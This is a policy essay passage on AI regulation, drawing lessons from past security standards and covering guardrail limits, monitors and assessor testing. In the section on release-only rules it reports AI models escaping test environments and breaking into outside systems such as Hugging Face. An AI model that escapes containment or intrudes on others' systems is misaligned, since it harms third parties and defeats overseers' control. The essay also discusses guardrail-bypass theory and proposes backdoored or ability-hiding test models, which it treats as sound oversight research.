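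The written requirement came 1.8 years after the SolarWinds attack was discovered, and the first deadline came 3.5 years after the discovery, which is faster than in most of the fifteen historical cases. This comparison makes the response look a little faster than it was, because attackers had already tampered with software updates before SolarWinds, for instance in 2017 to spread the destructive program NotPetya. The government could still act fairly quickly because it was setting conditions for its own purchases and didn't need a new law.

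It could end the requirement just as easily. On 23 January 2026, only 19 months after the first deadline, OMB's director withdrew both memoranda that had imposed it. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance before real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware.

Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an association of software companies, disputed part of this in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He wrote that SAFECode had not found the attestation "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would do most of the work anyway. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. Smaller suppliers may have found the attestation harder. Vought's claim that the process was unproven was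 better supported, though 19 months is a short time to prove that a rule prevents rare intrusions.

Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and decide for themselves what assurance they need. They may keep using the form, or ask for a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components. Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), expects the case-by-case approach to create more uncertainty for sellers. Smith's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency revised its recommended contents for these lists in July 2026. In the terms used for the other cases, supply-chain security has gone from a binding rule back to guidance.

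The attestation scheme also had weak verification, even before its repeal. RAND, which studied compliance rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, found that such rules need capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The attestation scheme had requirements, and agencies could enforce them by refusing to buy, but verification consisted mainly of a signed statement from the seller.

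Governments could set similar conditions for AI, and Microsoft has encouraged them to do so (Beard, 2025, *Microsoft encourages governments to adopt cyber procurement requirements for AI tools*). A large company can meet such conditions more easily than a small competitor, so Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* warns that it was hard to balance trusting suppliers with checking them under earlier cybersecurity purchasing rules, which also raised concerns about outside auditors.

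The government's buying power may also be weaker than it looks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million. That is less than half the annual revenue a developer needs to count as "large" under California's law. A company could give up its share if the conditions were too strict, although it might still want the prestige and future contracts.

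### What NIST's proof establishes

If no defence lasts, a rule could require companies to keep looking for new attacks and updating their defences. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supported this approach. Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). Its stated conclusion is that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and other controls meant to keep a model from producing what its operator forbids.

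Vassilev adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem from 1931, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The argument has four steps:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it had a longest member, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of that prompt and make a longer one.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
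3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. Then someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program is short. It consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

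The proof shows that any checker leaves some true statements about forbidden prompts unproved, but not that a forbidden prompt gets past the guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. The search in step 3 assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, and a filter that could do the same would block them. A filter that blocks every prompt would also let no attack through, though it would be useless. NIST's plain-language claim that "there will always be a way" to make an AI system disregard its rules therefore goes further than the proof.

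The main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited prompts and computing power. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But Vassilev argues that nobody could go through all the prompts, because there are "not enough resources on Earth".

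*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a related, more exact limit on filters that must block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. If the model can produce any text of any length, such a filter exists only when the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will eventually do. A filter that catches every violation of an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

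Neither result gives attackers a way to find a prompt that works, or gives an error rate for any actual safeguard. Amer and colleagues point out that a system can have infinitely many possible errors and still have a very low average error, just as there are infinitely many ways to misspell a word that hardly anyone misspells. Experiments provide a better argument for constant updating. Vassilev cites a 2025 study in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

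Amer and colleagues draw two practical conclusions that would suit a standard. The first is to control actions instead of judging text. A monitor that sees each action before it happens can perfectly enforce a rule such as "never send email to an address the user has not approved". The assistant may still follow a hidden instruction, but the monitor blocks the email. The second is to state a tolerated error rate for rules about the meaning or effect of a text, along with the kinds of use and attacker that the rate assumes. Committees would then have to agree on a number, a step that has held up the American standard on power analysis for years.

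NIST advises using red teams to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails whenever they find one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. European carmakers and American medical device makers already have to watch for new threats after they sell their products. But a company can hold meetings and write reports about monitoring without improving anything. For an auditor to be able to fail a company, the rule would need a deadline, such as 30 days to test every deployed assistant against a newly published attack.

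### Six ways the rules could fail

Getting a rule sooner helps only if the rule works. The first five failures below have already occurred in security standards. The last is more specific to AI, because an unreleased model with internet access can harm people outside the company that built it, unlike a car that is still in the factory.

| Failure | Earlier case | Early sign in AI rules | Possible remedy |
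|---|---|---|---|
| The rule names a danger but has no test | Power analysis in FIPS 140-3 | The law takes effect before anyone has been asked to write a test | A provisional test that applies until a better one replaces it |
| The deadline moves | SSL, SHA-1 and the EU's AI Act | Standards bodies miss their interim dates | Keep the date for new systems and extend it only for existing ones |
| The rule shrinks to what auditors can do | MasterCard's cut from ten web flaws to two | Assessments become cheap and fully automatic | Certificates that list what nobody tested |
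| Unsafe systems pass | Payment-card scans | Almost every system passes, and outsiders find the flaws | Send assessors systems with planted flaws |
| A new government repeals the rule | Software attestations | Officials drop plans to make the rule permanent | Put the duty in a statute and measure its benefits from the start |
| The rule applies only at release | No close precedent | Companies use models internally for months before assessing them | Start the duties when internal use begins |

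The missing tests may be the hardest to supply. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, so he knows the problem well but might also profit from the solution. A provisional test would be imperfect, and companies would complain about failing it. But it would still be better than an empty list of tests, because people would find its faults by using it.

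The Common Criteria scheme shows how a test can lose its purpose. Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, complained that laboratories judged products mainly on how well they matched their design objectives, so a product could win approval without being secure. In the same month Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told GCN (2007), "We're just going through the motions." Smart-card evaluations under the same scheme were more demanding because the laboratories attacked the cards themselves, so you can tell little about how hard a certification test is from the name of the scheme.

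A regulator could test AI assessors by giving them models with planted flaws. Rahaman and colleagues tested payment-card scanners this way, using an online shop with deliberate flaws. The regulator could train a model to hide an ability, or to obey a secret phrase, and send it to several assessors without telling them which model it was. Any assessor that passed the model would have to explain why. The exercise would be fairly cheap, and it could begin before anyone had agreed on a standard test. It would cover only flaws the regulator had thought of, so assessors who did well could still miss a new one.

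A clear early sign of the software attestations' repeal came a few months beforehand, when the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's plan to write the process into the permanent federal purchasing rules. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the administration disliked the requirement.

American AI policy could change just as quickly. Resilient Cyber's *The Regulation Pendulum* describes how the government planned to remove regulatory barriers in July 2025 and, less than a year later, was considering compulsory checks on models before release. Developers who expect another reversal have little reason to invest in compliance. A statute is harder to repeal than a memorandum, although the EU's postponement shows that legislatures change their minds too. Evidence of benefits would help rules last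 more than legal form alone would, since Vought could call the attestations unproven partly because nobody had published a measurement of what they achieved.

Incidents during testing have made it harder to defend rules that apply only at release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Taylor reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outsiders' systems during tests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the European AI Office about its incident, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. California's law covers internal use but concentrates on catastrophic risks, so an intrusion that injures nobody may fall below its thresholds.

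The 2026 policy proposal would deal with this by stationing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners could see decisions about a model months before release. But they would need skills that AI companies pay very well for, and after years inside a company they may start to see things its way. The proposal would also give NIST and other agencies six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level. Only one of the fifteen historical cases, the ban on SSL 3.0, had a written requirement that quickly, and a replacement for SSL 3.0 was already in use.

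### Sixty years of standards, and the danger of starting too early

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wrote a history of computer security standards for Microsoft with AI in mind. His account in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* begins in the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time. Defence and intelligence agencies wanted to know how to keep secrets from the other users. Many experts were sure that the answer was to set standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

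The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1985 is the early standard that best supports this verdict. Its higher grades required the computer to label users and files by level of secrecy and to stop anyone with a low clearance from reading a secret file, even if the file's owner wanted to share it. This suited an army but was of little use to an online shop. It wouldn't have stopped SQL injection, because the shop's own program has permission to read the database and the attacker only changes the program's query.

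Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, blamed the Orange Book's failure outside government on expensive tests, too few laboratories and a poor fit with civilian needs. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, similarly wrote that manufacturers lost interest because evaluations were slow and costly and rewarded features that customers didn't value. The Common Criteria eventually replaced the Orange Book, but evaluations were still slow. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that they commonly took 10 to 18 months. Helmut Kurth, whose laboratory carried out evaluations, said they could take two to four weeks if the evaluators worked alongside the developers.

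People writing AI rules could make the same mistake. A committee that had written a detailed standard in early 2023 might have required chatbots to have filters for suspicious phrases, just before companies began connecting models to email and web browsers. Companies would have bought the filters, auditors would have learned to check them, and both would have had a reason to keep them. CSET adds that it is hard to decide what an AI standard should cover because AI has no universal definitions and its uses are multiplying rapidly.

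Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises Baker's study and seven others, on fields from aviation to gene editing. The experts agreed that early design choices matter because they are hard to undo. They also described a trade-off in strict testing before release, as in aviation and medicine, which gives strong assurance but adapts slowly. In cybersecurity and bank stress tests, regulators use results more to learn about risks than to punish failures. Microsoft would have an easier time under this second approach, so its summary calls for some caution, but the trade-off also appears in the historical cases.

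A wrong standard can do as much harm as a missing one. When card companies and federal agencies withdrew methods they had approved, the final deadline came between 3.7 and 8.9 years after the attack was published. But waiting doesn't avoid this harm, as the retailers who installed WEP after researchers had broken it learned.

The argument against premature standards applies mainly to rules that prescribe a particular method. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, a ban on a clearly harmful result, or a rule that an assistant must ask before it sends money. These rules are unlikely to become wrong when the technology changes. The computing-power thresholds in the European and Californian laws are more likely to become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. The EU allowed for this by letting the Commission change its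 threshold without a new law.

Legislators can separate the lasting duty from the test in the same way, and put the test in a document that specialists revise every year. NIST chose this structure for FIPS 140-3, and it would have worked well if the list of tests had not stayed empty. An AI law could prevent that by specifying what happens if the specialists miss their deadline. For example, until they publish a test, a team chosen by the regulator could attack each system for a fixed number of days, and the system would fail if the team succeeded with less effort than a minimum set by the law.
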